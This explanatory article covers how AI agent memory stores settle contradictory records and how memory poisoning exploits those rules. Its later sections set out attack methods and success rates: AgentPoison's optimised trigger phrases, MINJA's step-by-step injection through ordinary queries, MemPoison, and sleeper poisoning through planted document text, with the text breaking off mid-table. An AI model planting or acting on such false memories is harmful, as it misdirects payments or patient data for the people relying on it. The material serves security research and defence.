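# How AI agents settle contradictory memories, and how false records exploit it

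## How an agent stores and retrieves memories

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model. The model reads a request, calls tools such as an email client or a payments system, and works through a task in many steps. Agents that serve the same person or company for weeks keep notes between sessions in a memory store, which is a database or sometimes a few text files outside the model. Each stored item, called a record, has content (usually a sentence or two) and metadata, the fields that describe it, such as its author and date.

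Records in a store come to contradict one another over time because people move, suppliers change banks, or someone mistypes a number. The agent can act on only one value, so the software or the model has to choose between records, usually by date, source, author or the number of records that agree. An attacker may be able to manipulate any of these. Security researchers use the term memory poisoning for getting a false or harmful record into the store so that it affects later sessions. If a poisoned record has a recent date and a reputable source, the software or the model can choose it over the correct one.

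For example, a firm might use an agent to pay its invoices. The bank account of one supplier, Northgate Supplies, is a slot, which means it is one property of one thing and should hold one value at a time. The agent's memory store holds two records for this slot. Record A, which the finance manager entered on 3 March, gives an account ending in 4417. Record B is dated 2 April, gives an account ending in 9082 and has the supplier's portal in its source field. Record B is false, but nothing in the store marks it as false, and the agent has a Northgate invoice to pay.

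### Why the model needs an outside store

A language model can read only so much text at once. Developers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) estimated that Llama 2's window held about 60 chat messages and GPT-4 Turbo's about 2,600. Windows soon grew much larger. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) credited Google's Gemini with at least 10 million tokens, but argued that larger windows only postpone the problem. A working relationship that lasts months outgrows any window, and the one remark that matters ends up buried under thousands of tokens about something else.

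A larger window improves recall within a session, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, but the main problem is that nothing in it carries over to the next session unless other software saves it and puts it back. Giving the model the full history also costs more than retrieving from a store. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), a vendor's account of its own product, gives under 7,000 tokens per question for retrieval and 25,000 or more for the full history.

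### One record from start to finish

Record A began as a chat message on 3 March, when the finance manager told the agent that Northgate's account number ends in 4417. The agent's software received the message as an observation. An observation can also be an email, a web page or the output of a tool, and its author may then be a stranger.

In the next step, extraction, a model reads the exchange and writes out whatever seems worth keeping as short facts, here something like "Northgate Supplies' bank account ends 4417". This rewriting is called consolidation, and it can lose details such as an "I think" in the original message. The step is optional. Mem0's *Add Memories* page documents a setting that skips the extraction model and stores each message word for word.

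Designs differ in what triggers a write. Mem0 runs extraction on the exchanges that a developer sends to it. In MemGPT, the model itself issues the write commands, and the surrounding software warns it when the context window is about 70% full so that it can save what matters. At 100%, the software replaces a batch of messages, such as half of them, with a summary.

Once the store has the record, it builds an index entry. A second, smaller model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This can take a while. Chhikara and colleagues found that searches of Zep, a store that keeps dated facts in a graph, often failed right after a write and did considerably better when they repeated them several hours later. (They sell a rival product, and the test dates from 2025.)

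The record sits unused until 10 April, when an invoice from Northgate arrives. The agent's software turns the task into a query such as "bank account for Northgate Supplies", computes the query's embedding and looks for records whose embeddings are close to it. The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The software pastes the few closest records into the prompt, and the model reads them along with the invoice and its instructions.

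Lin and colleagues divide the memory cycle into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and roll back. They treat these as one cycle because an attack can enter in one phase and do its damage in another. A false record may be written in a session that closes weeks before a payment depends on that record, so a check limited to one session cannot cover both events.

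### Four kinds of store

The simplest store is a log of the raw conversation turns in order. MemGPT keeps one, called recall storage, where messages stay indefinitely after they leave the context window. Packer and colleagues tested it by asking questions about earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly when it had only a summary of the past five sessions, and 92.5% when it could search the full log. But logs get long, and they don't indicate which of two conflicting statements still holds.

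A vector index is a collection of embeddings, each attached to the text it came from. Developers build one over chat turns, documents or extracted facts, so it often sits on top of another kind of store. A search of the index finds record A even if the query is "where do we send Northgate's money". But the index has no slots. Two sentences that differ only in four digits get nearly the same embedding, so a search that finds one will tend to find the other.

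A list of extracted facts keeps the output of consolidation and may discard the conversation behind it. Mem0's store is the best documented example. The memory files of coding agents are a simpler, related form. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) traces these files back to the idea of an agent managing its own memory.

In a graph of dated facts, the nodes are things (Northgate Supplies, an account) and the edges are dated relations between them. Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, explain that a graph makes it convenient to add validity intervals, markers for facts that no longer hold, and links from a fact back to the conversation that supports it. They also note that keeping this evidence takes more storage, but keeping only the facts risks passing along extraction errors.

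| Kind of store | How it holds record A | What a later, different value does |
|---|---|---|
| Log of raw turns | The finance manager's message, verbatim | Joins the end of the log |
| Vector index | A text with its embedding | Becomes a second entry close to the first |
| List of extracted facts | "Northgate Supplies' bank account ends 4417" | Replaces the old fact or sits beside it, depending on the write step |
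| Graph of dated facts | An edge from Northgate to the account, valid from 3 March | Becomes a new edge; the old edge may get an end date |

### Mem0's write step

Mem0's original design put the treatment of contradictions into a single decision at writing time. Chhikara and colleagues describe two phases. In the extraction phase the model receives a running summary of the conversation, the ten preceding messages and the newest pair of messages, and it returns candidate facts from that pair. In the update phase the store looks up the ten existing records most similar to each candidate. The model (GPT-4o-mini in their experiments) compares them and picks one of four operations:

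- ADD, if the store has nothing similar. This is what happens to record A on 3 March.
- UPDATE, if the candidate adds detail to an existing record, say that Northgate also wants payment within 30 days. The fuller text replaces the old one, provided it really does contain more information.
- DELETE, if the candidate contradicts an existing record. A user whose record gives New York as home mentions living in San Francisco, and the New York record goes.
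- NOOP, meaning no operation, if the store already has the fact or the fact is irrelevant.

The pseudocode's DELETE branch removes the contradicted record but has no line that stores the new fact, so read literally, it leaves the user from New York with no home city on record. Presumably the working code added the new fact in a separate step. More importantly, the classification takes as input the text of the candidate and the records already in the store. Nothing in the pseudocode or the description around it checks who wrote a fact or where it came from. When two facts contradict each other, whichever arrives later can delete the earlier one.

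The same paper describes a more careful graph variant. When a new relation conflicts with an old one, a model decides whether the old one is obsolete. If it is, the store marks it invalid without erasing it.

Mem0 dropped the four-way decision in April 2026 because, according to its announcement, overwrites sometimes erased key information and deletes sometimes removed things that mattered later. The current write step makes one model call and can only add records, so when a user moves, both the old and new cities stay in the store. A May 2026 outside review of the open-source code, also titled *Mem0*, likewise found that the live code path looks up similar records to avoid duplicates and then inserts new ones. The new version also stores the agent's own statements from the conversation, which the old one often ignored, and gives them the same weight as the user's. An agent that repeats a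 mistake can therefore now create a record of it.

An add-only store has to resolve contradictions when memories are retrieved. According to Mem0's *Platform* documentation, retrieval is now meant to rank current information above old. The company's own results suggest that this is hard. On BEAM, a benchmark that tests memory over 1 million and 10 million tokens of material, Mem0 scored 64.1 and 48.6 overall, but 35.7 and 32.5 on questions about resolving contradictions. At 1 million tokens, that was its lowest score in any of the ten categories.

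### How a store ranks its records

A store with thousands of records needs a rule for choosing the handful to pass on. The best-known rule comes from Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who built a simulated town of 25 characters and gave each one a running log of experiences. Every record gets a score:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of hours of game time in the simulated town since the record was last retrieved. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives the record when it enters the log. For example, cleaning a room got a 2 and asking someone on a date got an 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the record and the query. The software rescales each of the three to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting the lowest value among the records and dividing by the range, and gives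 each a weight α of 1.

Suppose the agent looks up the account for Northgate at 9:00 on 10 April. It last retrieved record A at 9:00 on 31 March, 240 hours earlier, to pay the previous invoice. Record B entered the store at 9:00 on 2 April, 192 hours earlier, and has not been retrieved since, so its recency is measured from when it was stored. Suppose also that the model rated the importance of A at 6 and B at 7, because a change of account is more eventful than an account detail, and that both records have a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the query. Across the whole store, recency runs from 0 to 1, importance from 1 to 10 and cosine similarity from 0.20 to 0.90.

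| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | 0.995²⁴⁰ = 0.30 | 0.995¹⁹² = 0.38 |
| Importance | (6 − 1) / 9 = 0.56 | (7 − 1) / 9 = 0.67 |
| Relevance | (0.83 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.90 | (0.83 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.90 |
| Score | 1.76 | 1.95 |

Record B scores slightly higher, but the software uses the score only to rank records. It adds the top-ranked records to the prompt until the space runs out, so both very likely go in. B's lead could also easily disappear. If the agent had looked up record A the day before, A's recency would be 0.89 and its total 2.34. "Recency" measures how recently the agent used a record, so a years-old fact that the agent consults daily counts as recent. Each retrieval raises the record's recency, which makes the next retrieval more likely. The score doesn't depend on who wrote the record or where it came from.

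According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme. At least one, Mem0, no longer does. Its current release combines similarity of meaning with keyword and named-entity matches, and adds an adjustment for time-related questions.

### The fields, and who fills them in

The metadata fields that matter when records disagree include source, author and status. The source is where the content came from, such as a form or an email. The author is the person or program that wrote the record. The two often differ. For example, if an agent reads a web page and saves a note about it, the agent is the author and the page is the source. The status shows whether a record is current or has been superseded, meaning that a newer record has replaced it.

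The other two are times. Valid time is the period during which the stated value is said to hold in the world. Recording time is when the store received the record. An older version of Zep's documentation illustrates the difference with a marriage. The wedding day belongs to valid time, and the day Zep learned of the wedding is the recording time.

| Field | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Account ends 4417 | Account ends 9082 |
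| Source | Direct entry | Supplier's portal |
| Author | Finance manager | Blank |
| Valid time | From 3 March, no end | From 2 April, no end |
| Recording time | 3 March | 2 April |
| Status | Current | Current |

The strength of such a table as evidence about the bank account depends on who filled in each cell. Declared metadata are fields that the writer supplies or that software copies from the content. System-assigned metadata are fields that the receiving software sets and the writer cannot choose. The same field can be declared in one product and system-assigned in another.

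Source is typically declared. In Mem0's interface a caller may attach any labels it likes, and the documentation's own example is a "source" label with the value "onboarding_form". Creation time looks like the kind of thing a system would assign, and by default it is, but a caller of the same interface can send a timestamp that backdates it. Mem0's *Memory Timestamps* page gives an ordinary reason for this: a firm that moves years of history into a new store wants to keep the original dates. The permission is reasonable, and it means that a date in the store may be a date that somebody typed. (Whether an attacker can reach that parameter depends on the application in front of the store. Text in an email cannot set it unless the application copies dates out of emails.)

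Valid time is even harder to determine, because it usually comes from the content. According to Zep's *Facts* page, the software infers it from the text and a reference time attached to the message. If the reference time is 15 May, "Bob works at Acme" is dated 15 May, and "Bob started working at Acme one week ago" is dated 8 May. Similarly, according to SurrealDB's *Temporal validity* page, a fact from a document may take its start date from an effective date in that document. In both cases, whoever writes the text can influence the date.

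*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter way to record authorship, used in MemClaw, a commercial store that several agents share. When an agent connects with its own credential, the gateway determines the agent's identity from that credential and discards any identity the agent sends, so the system assigns the author field. The field identifies only the agent that wrote the record. If an agent copied a false account number from a web page, the field would still correctly name that agent as the author.

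Metadata can affect an answer even if the model never sees it, because software can use it to filter records before ranking them. AWS tested this in its AgentCore Memory service with 151 questions about long conversations. Filtering by metadata raised accuracy from 40% to 64% overall, and from 16% to 69% on questions tied to a boundary such as a date or a department. The test used honest data. If a record's writer declares the value of the field used for filtering, the writer can influence which records the agent finds.

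The model usually gets little of the information stored with a memory. Zep puts each fact into the prompt with the dates between which it was valid, but leaves out the dates on which the store recorded and invalidated it. Zep also warns developers that the fields do not establish that a fact is true. In their 2025 experiments, Chhikara and colleagues gave the model timestamped memories and told it to prefer the most recent one if memories contradicted each other. Mem0's search results currently include each memory's creation date and any labels the caller attached, so a developer can pass them to the model. But the sample code in Mem0's current release copies only the text of the top three results into the prompt. If a developer starts from that code and the search returns both Northgate records, the model gets two nearly identical lines, one ending in 4417 and the other in 9082, with no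 date or author on either.

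## What counts as a conflict, and the four ways to settle one

Software can only settle a contradiction that it detects, so it needs a definition of one. Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, a paper that applies database theory to agent memory, gives an exact definition. Each stored fact has a subject, a predicate (the property), an object (the value) and a period of valid time. Two facts contradict each other when

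- they have the same subject and the same predicate,
- they have different objects, and
- their valid times share at least one instant.

A subject and a predicate together identify a slot. In the invoice example, Northgate Supplies is the subject, its bank account is the predicate, and 4417 and 9082 are the objects. Record A holds from 3 March and record B from 2 April, and neither has an end date, so they conflict from 2 April onwards.

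A period in this scheme includes its first instant but not its last. Two periods can be related in time in thirteen ways, and nine of them count as overlap. In the other four, one period ends before the other begins or exactly when it does. If the store closes record A on 2 April, A's period ends exactly when B's begins, and the conflict disappears. Many conflicts therefore exist only because a record has no end date. In the 3 March message, the finance manager gave an account number but didn't say how long it would stay valid.

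### Changes, corrections and exceptions

The right way to settle a conflict depends on how it came about. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three cases: a newer state replaces an older one, a user corrects an error, or both statements are true, but in different circumstances.

Suppose first that Northgate really changed banks on 2 April. Each record was true in its time, so the store should mark A as ending on that date and keep it. The agent can then pay the next invoice correctly and still say where the March payment went.

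Now suppose the finance manager mistyped the number on 3 March, and the correct number, ending in 4471, arrived on 5 March. These two records also meet the definition. A newest-wins rule picks the right number for today's payment. But if it closes the old record on 5 March, the store's history will show Northgate with an account ending in 4417 for two days, though it never had one. A correction should withdraw the old value for the whole period, so the store has to distinguish corrections from real changes.

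Newest-wins handles the third case badly. In an example from *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user prefers coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. If the store saves these as "preferred drink: coffee" and "preferred drink: milk", the records have the same subject, the same predicate, different objects and overlapping periods, so the definition counts them as a conflict even though both are true. Newest-wins then discards the coffee record and gets every morning wrong until the user mentions coffee again, when it discards the milk record. The store caused this conflict by describing the property too coarsely, and separate predicates for "preferred morning drink" and "preferred evening drink" would avoid it. The same problem arises, with more money at stake, when a supplier has one account for euro invoices and another for dollar invoices.

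Nguyen and colleagues therefore warn against applying a single newest-wins rule to all three cases. But the records often don't show which case applies. If Northgate had really changed banks, the store could hold the same records A and B, with the same dates and sources.

### Four strategies

According to Wang, stores in use settle conflicts in one of four ways. The paper's running example is a record that Alice takes penicillin, valid from March, and a second record, which another writer adds on 15 April, that she takes amoxicillin. (Patients often take two medicines at once, so the example assumes that the slot holds only one.)

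| Strategy | What decides | Alice's medication | Northgate's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last writer wins | The later recording time | Amoxicillin | Record B |
| Evidence-weighted choice | The higher confidence score, then the later recording time | Whichever record has the higher score | Depends on the scores for the finance manager's entry and the portal |
| Waiting for confirmation | An answer from outside the store | A clinician decides | The payment waits until someone confirms the account |
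| A rule per kind of fact | A policy written in advance | The formulary, a list of approved drugs, decides | A rule that only the finance manager may change accounts would keep record A |

Last writer wins is simple, but the last record to arrive may contain outdated information. If a February letter that mentions a third drug reaches the store on 20 April, the February drug wins. Evidence weighting compares two confidence scores between 0 and 1, so it avoids this error only if the method that produced the scores is reliable.

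Waiting for confirmation brings in knowledge that the store doesn't have, but it causes a delay and takes somebody's time. Abtahi, Rahnema and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Memanto*, a vendor's paper about its own memory product, that a store should flag a contradiction and not silently overwrite the old value. With a rule for each kind of fact, nobody has to step in when a conflict arises, but somebody must have foreseen that conflict. Such rules can treat a birthplace, which never changes, differently from a home address, and some stores use them to rank sources by trust.

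All four strategies in Wang's design store the chosen value in a current row and the rejected value in an audit row, which ordinary searches skip but an investigator can read. If the incoming fact is rejected, the existing one stays current.

In the published algorithm, the incoming fact carries the label that selects the strategy. If an application let an outside writer set that label, the writer could choose "last writer wins" for a fact that should wait for confirmation.

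### Failures in the settling itself

Wang describes three failures that can occur whichever value is true.

In the first, a model judge decides differently on replay. Suppose a model picks amoxicillin, the server crashes, and the software processes the same two records again after restarting. A model's output can vary between runs, so it may now pick penicillin. If it picks amoxicillin with probability p, two independent runs give different answers with probability p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). A judge that picks amoxicillin nine times out of ten therefore gives a different answer on 18% of repeats.

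Wang's remedy is to save each verdict, together with the records and model settings that produced it, and reread it instead of asking the model again. In a test with one shared judge model, five versions without such a log gave inconsistent verdicts on an average of 17% to 20% of repeats. The version with the log gave none in 245 repeats. The log makes all verdicts repeatable, including wrong ones, and two firms that give the judge different instructions can still get different verdicts. When Wang had four models grade answers that were deliberately only partly right, changing the instructions and the randomness setting altered the verdict on 51% to 85% of them.

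Another failure comes from processes that run at the same time. Suppose one process reads everything the store has on Alice's medication and saves the conclusion that she takes penicillin. Meanwhile, a second process lowers the confidence score of the penicillin record. They write to different rows, so the database detects no collision and accepts both changes. The saved conclusion no longer matches the scores it was based on. Database engineers call this write skew, and they prevent it by running the two processes one after the other.

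The remaining failure is the loss of the overwritten fact, as with Mem0's original DELETE operation. If the amoxicillin record turns out to be a mistake, a store that erased the penicillin record cannot restore it.

Wang, who created TOKI and conducted the audit, reports that TOKI had none of these failures and that all six other agent-memory systems, counting two versions of Mem0 separately, had at least one. Some verdicts come from running the other systems' code, and others from Wang's reconstruction of their logic. Six of the fifteen checks that used the real code gave no verdict. The verdict on the newer Mem0 is especially hard to apply to the current product because the paper says in one place that this version settles conflicts at retrieval and in another that it still votes on additions, updates and deletions.

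The audit also doesn't show that TOKI leads to better answers. Wang compared TOKI's accuracy with that of Mem0, Graphiti and Zep on 50 questions, found no clear difference, and claims no advantage. With so few questions, the test had only a 42% chance of detecting a real difference of five percentage points. An agent whose store avoids all three failures could still send Northgate's money to the wrong account.

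### Settling at writing, at retrieval or in the answer

TOKI and the original Mem0 settle a conflict when the new record arrives. Every later search then finds one current value, but the software has to choose that value before it receives the question.

A store can also keep both records and choose between them at retrieval. *CALM* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who moves from Seattle to Boston. The Seattle record is wrong for "Where do I live?" but necessary for "Where did I live before?". CALM is a layer of software between the search and the prompt. When it detects a strong enough conflict, it marks the older record as superseded and caps its validity score at 0.15, but doesn't delete it.

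When a question comes in, CALM filters out clearly unsuitable records and gives each of the others four scores from 0 to 1: its relevance to the question, its validity, its fit with the time and circumstances asked about, and one minus a risk score. The simpler version of CALM averages the four and admits records above a threshold. Suppose the Seattle record has a relevance of 0.9 and a validity of 0.15 for both questions. For the question about the current home, its fit might be 0.1 and its risk 0.9, for an average of 0.31. For the question about the previous home, a fit of 0.9 and a risk of 0.2 would give 0.69.

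Li and colleagues tested a version with a trained scoring function on LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. With GPT-4.1-mini, it answered 94.9% of the questions about updated facts correctly, compared with 89.7% for the best rival system. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 80.8% and the best rival scored 83.3%. These are the developers' own results, and in both cases the model that answered the questions also graded the answers.

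The last way is to put both records in the prompt and let the answering model choose, as Chhikara and colleagues did when they told the model to prefer the most recent memory. That instruction works only if the prompt includes the dates, and the outcome depends on how well the model follows it each time.

A conflict can also go unnoticed at any of these points. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) studies teams in which two agents hold contradictory claims. Both agents have to retrieve and report their claims before any model can compare them. Even within a single store, if a search for Northgate's account returns record B but not record A, the answering model gets one clear number and no sign of a dispute. Systems that settle conflicts at writing can miss them too. The original Mem0 compared each new fact with the ten most similar records, so it would have missed a contradicting record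 that ranked eleventh. A lookup by exact subject and predicate misses a conflict if one record's predicate is "bank account" and the other's is "payment details".

### How well systems handle conflicts without an attacker

Tao and colleagues built MemConflict to test all of this on conflicts that arise in ordinary use. They had a language model simulate 12 users, each with about 52 chat sessions set between 2022 and 2025. That comes to roughly 204,000 tokens per user. Human reviewers checked the dialogues. The benchmark contains three types of conflict:

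- In a dynamic conflict, something about the user really changes, such as where they live, and the later value is right.
- In a static conflict, a later session contradicts a fact that cannot change, such as a birthplace, and the benchmark counts the earlier value as right.
- In a conditional conflict, two preferences hold in different circumstances. The question names one preference and asks when it applies.

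The researchers also planted similar facts about friends and relatives as distractions. They asked each question immediately after the session that completed the conflict. Each user had an average of 91 dynamic, 17 static and 17 conditional questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, in brackets, the percentage of questions for which the top three records the system retrieved included the one with the right answer.

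| System | Dynamic | Static | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36 (52) | 26 (36) | 71 (81) |
| LangMem | 50 (78) | 19 (32) | 16 (20) |
| Letta | 40 (54) | 22 (42) | 84 (90) |
| MemOS | 38 (55) | 44 (57) | 84 (89) |
| Mem0 | 12 (20) | 19 (29) | 77 (82) |
| Memobase | 41 (59) | 42 (53) | 24 (30) |

Even on plain changes of fact, no system answered more than half the questions correctly. Most errors came from retrieval. Mem0, for instance, had the current value among its top three records for only a fifth of the dynamic questions. LangMem, by contrast, retrieved the right record for 78% of them but answered only 50% correctly, so the model often gave a wrong answer even when it had the right record. LangMem was the best system on dynamic conflicts but the worst on conditional ones. Tao and colleagues suggest that systems that update well don't necessarily preserve the link between a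 preference and the circumstances it applies to.

Static conflicts are the closest of the three to an attack, because a false statement arrives after a true one. The best system, MemOS, answered 44% of static questions correctly. One of the paper's authors works at MemTensor, the company behind MemOS. The other 56% includes cases in which the system found neither value, so it doesn't measure how often the false value won. The systems were also poor at noticing the contradiction, with a best score of 25% when the researchers asked about it directly. Memobase gave the right value for 42% of static questions but recognised the contradiction in only 7%, so a correct answer doesn't show that the system resolved the conflict.

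The static scores need some caution. The benchmark treats the first statement as true, but the procedure for writing the dialogues doesn't require any hint that the second is a mistake. A real user who later gives a different birthplace may well be correcting an earlier error. A system that always kept the first value would do well on these questions but ignore every honest correction.

All six systems also did worse when 20 to 25 sessions separated the competing statements than when 5 to 10 did. Longer histories lowered the scores too, and removing the planted facts about other people raised them.

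An older benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, tests a simpler kind of conflict on a larger scale. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) introduced it along with a task called FactConsolidation, in which a system reads a long stream of numbered facts, some of which replace earlier ones. *MoM* (2026) describes versions with 455, 4,580 and 18,332 facts. In these, 55% to 63% of the slots change value at least once, and the later fact always counts as current. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) notes that the updates are counterfactual, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training. Single-hop questions ask for one value, while multi-hop questions require linking facts, for example to find the birthplace of a company's current head.

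Multi-hop conflicts are much harder. Abtahi and colleagues report that every method in the original evaluation failed on them. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) ran four sets of 100 questions in June 2026, two single-hop and two multi-hop. One system, LETHE with an added language model, scored 100 on two of the sets and 28 and 17 on the others, presumably the multi-hop ones. The scoring checked whether the correct answer's text appeared in the top ten retrieved results. A score of 100 means the search always found the current value, perhaps alongside the old one, but doesn't show that a model would have chosen it.

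The same paper cites Reddy and Challaram (2026), who made that choice with a fixed rule instead of a model's judgement. The rule takes the fact with the highest serial number, and it raised accuracy on FactConsolidation by 10.8 percentage points. It suits this benchmark because the serial numbers are reliable and the benchmark defines the highest-numbered fact as correct. With the records in Northgate's account numbered in order of arrival, the rule would choose record B.

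## How false records get into a store

Record B can win a conflict only if someone gets it into the store. How they do this determines which of its fields they can set, so a rule for settling conflicts may stop one attacker but not another.

### Four kinds of attacker

The weakest attacker is an outsider who supplies a web page, an email or another document that the agent reads. Putting text in such material to change what the agent does is called prompt injection. Its effect normally ends with the session, but the agent may save the text, or a conclusion drawn from it, as a record. The outsider can't read the store and takes no part in the later session that uses the record.

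An ordinary user of a shared agent has better access, because whatever they type reaches the agent as a legitimate request. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of workplace assistants that serve a whole Slack channel and keep one memory for all its members. (A different Wang wrote *TOKI*.) Any member can influence what the assistant later tells the others, and so can anyone who takes over a member's account.

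A compromised agent or data feed writes false records to the store with a credential that the store accepts. An agent that hasn't been compromised may also write them. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, points out that an agent that reads another agent's memory takes on any false information in it.

The strongest attacker has direct write access and can edit the database or the memory files.

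| Attacker | Source and valid time | Author | Recording time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who supplies a document | Can choose both if the software copies them from the text | Typically the agent or the user who was reading | The store's own clock |
| Ordinary user of a shared agent | Can choose both in the same way | The user's real account | The store's own clock, but the user picks the moment |
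| Compromised agent or feed | Can choose any value the interface accepts | The real name of the agent if the store checks credentials, otherwise any name | The store's own clock, unless callers may send a timestamp, as Mem0 allows |
| Someone with direct write access | Any value | Any value | Any value |

Even the weakest attacker could create record B. A forged notice could name the supplier's portal and give 2 April as the date the new account takes effect. Software that copies these details would put them into the source and valid-time fields. The recording time would be accurate, because the store did receive the record on 2 April.

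### From a stored record to harm

A false record does no harm just by sitting in the store. A later search has to return it, and the agent has to act on it:

chance of harm = chance that the store keeps the record × chance that a search then returns it × chance that the agent then acts on it

If these chances are 90%, 50% and 40%, the attack works in 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18% of cases. The injection success rate is the first factor alone, the share of attempts that leave a harmful record in the store. The attack success rate is the share of later test cases in which the agent does or says what the attacker wanted. Papers use both names inconsistently, and some report only the last factor, which is always at least as high as the product.

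### Two early attacks

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on agents that look up past tasks and use them as worked examples. The attacker can add a few records to the store, for instance because the agent draws on a public source that anyone can edit. Each record pairs a harmful action with a harmless request that contains a trigger, a short phrase the attacker has prepared.

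An optimisation program searches for a trigger phrase that places the embeddings of requests containing it close together and far from those of ordinary requests. A request with the trigger then lands next to the poisoned records and retrieves them. Ordinary requests still retrieve genuine records, so the agent seems to work normally. The program also checks that the phrase makes the harmful action likely and reads naturally in a sentence.

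Chen and colleagues tested this attack on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for health records, with poisoned records making up less than 0.1% of the store. Searches returned a poisoned record in 82% of cases, and the full attack succeeded in 63%. The abstract gives an attack success rate above 80%, which is closer to the retrieval figure. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. They also argue that they can effectively ensure that every retrieved record is poisoned. If so, the retrieved records would not conflict, and no rule for choosing between them would apply.

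This attack needs write access, and somebody has to get the trigger into the victim's request. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed both requirements with an attack called MINJA. Their attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one store for everybody. Each record consists of a past request and the reasoning that the agent wrote in response. The aim is to make the agent look up patient B whenever someone asks about patient A:

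1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a made-up explanation of why A's data is now under B's number.
2. The agent accepts the explanation, writes reasoning that starts from it, and looks up B. The request and the reasoning go into the store together.
3. The attacker asks again with less and less of the explanation. The earlier records now serve as examples, so the agent keeps producing the same reasoning.
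4. In the end, the store holds an ordinary question about A with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor asks about A, the agent finds this record and follows its example.

The agent wrote the harmful reasoning itself, and the author field, if there is one, correctly names a real user. In this design, user feedback also determines whether the agent keeps a record, so the attacker can presumably approve their own records.

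Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a health-record agent and a question-answering agent. They ran all three on GPT-4 and two of them also on GPT-4o. The injection success rate averaged 98.2%, and the attack success rate averaged 76.8%.

Both attacks are now dated and don't fit how many current products work. As Wang and colleagues point out, they assume the store keeps whatever arrives, while systems such as Mem0 first extract facts and rewrite them. Rewriting can drop a trigger or separate it from the false claim. The *MemPoison* attack gets around this by joining the trigger and the claim in one coherent statement and making the trigger look like a name, because models tend to copy names unchanged. It reached success rates of up to 95%.

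### When the store already holds honest records

MINJA's high rates also depend on what else is in the store. In January 2026, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a health-record agent with 50 variants of the made-up explanation, all for the same pair of patients. They tested it first with a store that began empty, then with one that began with six honest records, two of them about the patient under attack. The table shows the attack success rates.

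| Store before the attack | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six honest records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six honest records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six honest records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The prompt had room for three records, and the honest ones usually displaced the harmful ones. Retrieving more records brought the harmful ones back into the prompt. Increasing the attacker's preparatory messages from two to four made no significant difference.

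Llama's injection success rate stayed above 93% in every condition. Even when the attack success rate was zero, the store held many harmful records, but they had no effect. For GPT-4o-mini, the reported injection rate fell from 100% to 27%, then returned to 100% when the agent retrieved ten records. Since the rate depends on retrieval, it presumably counts the harmful records that reached the prompt, not all those in the store.

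The attack gets harder as the number of honest records close to the question grows. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that it would be very hard in a hospital system with millions of records, but most of those records would be about other patients and would rarely compete for a place in the prompt. Similarly, a firm may have a million records but only one that gives Northgate's bank account, so a search that returns the top three would still have room for record B.

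The same study tested a defence based on trust scores. Before the store accepts a record, a guard model rates it from 0 to 1 on criteria such as relevance and the safety of any code in it. Software then adjusts the score, partly by comparing the agent's answer with the correct one from the test data, which a working hospital wouldn't have. The store accepts only records with a high enough score, and scores fall as records age.

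The researchers sent 101 attack requests through this defence twice, with a different model each time. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate records, including the honest ones, which left the store empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of them poisoned, and gave each a perfect score of 1.0. No threshold could have separated the poisoned records from the 28 honest ones with the same score, and an evidence-weighted rule for settling conflicts would have favoured them over any honest record with a lower score. The study doesn't report how often the agent would have acted on the poisoned records.

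### An attacker who only supplies a page

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with much less access than the one in MINJA. The attacker can't talk to the agent and controls only a document that the user asks the agent to read. In that document, the attacker plants text meant to make the agent save a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a brand or a standing wish to have files sent to a certain address. The paper calls this sleeper memory poisoning because the record may lie unused until a related task comes up.

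To write the text, the researchers had one model propose versions and another explain why some failed. This produced a single template that fits many documents and false memories. They tried it on 700 combinations, 500 aimed at what the assistant says and 200 at what it does with its tools. The table shows the results for the 200 tool-use combinations, in percent. In the first column, the model saves memories itself, and in the second, a separate program such as Mem0 decides what to save.

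| Model | Stored (model saves) | Stored (separate program saves) | Retrieved for a related task | Acted on, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 | 98 | 83 |
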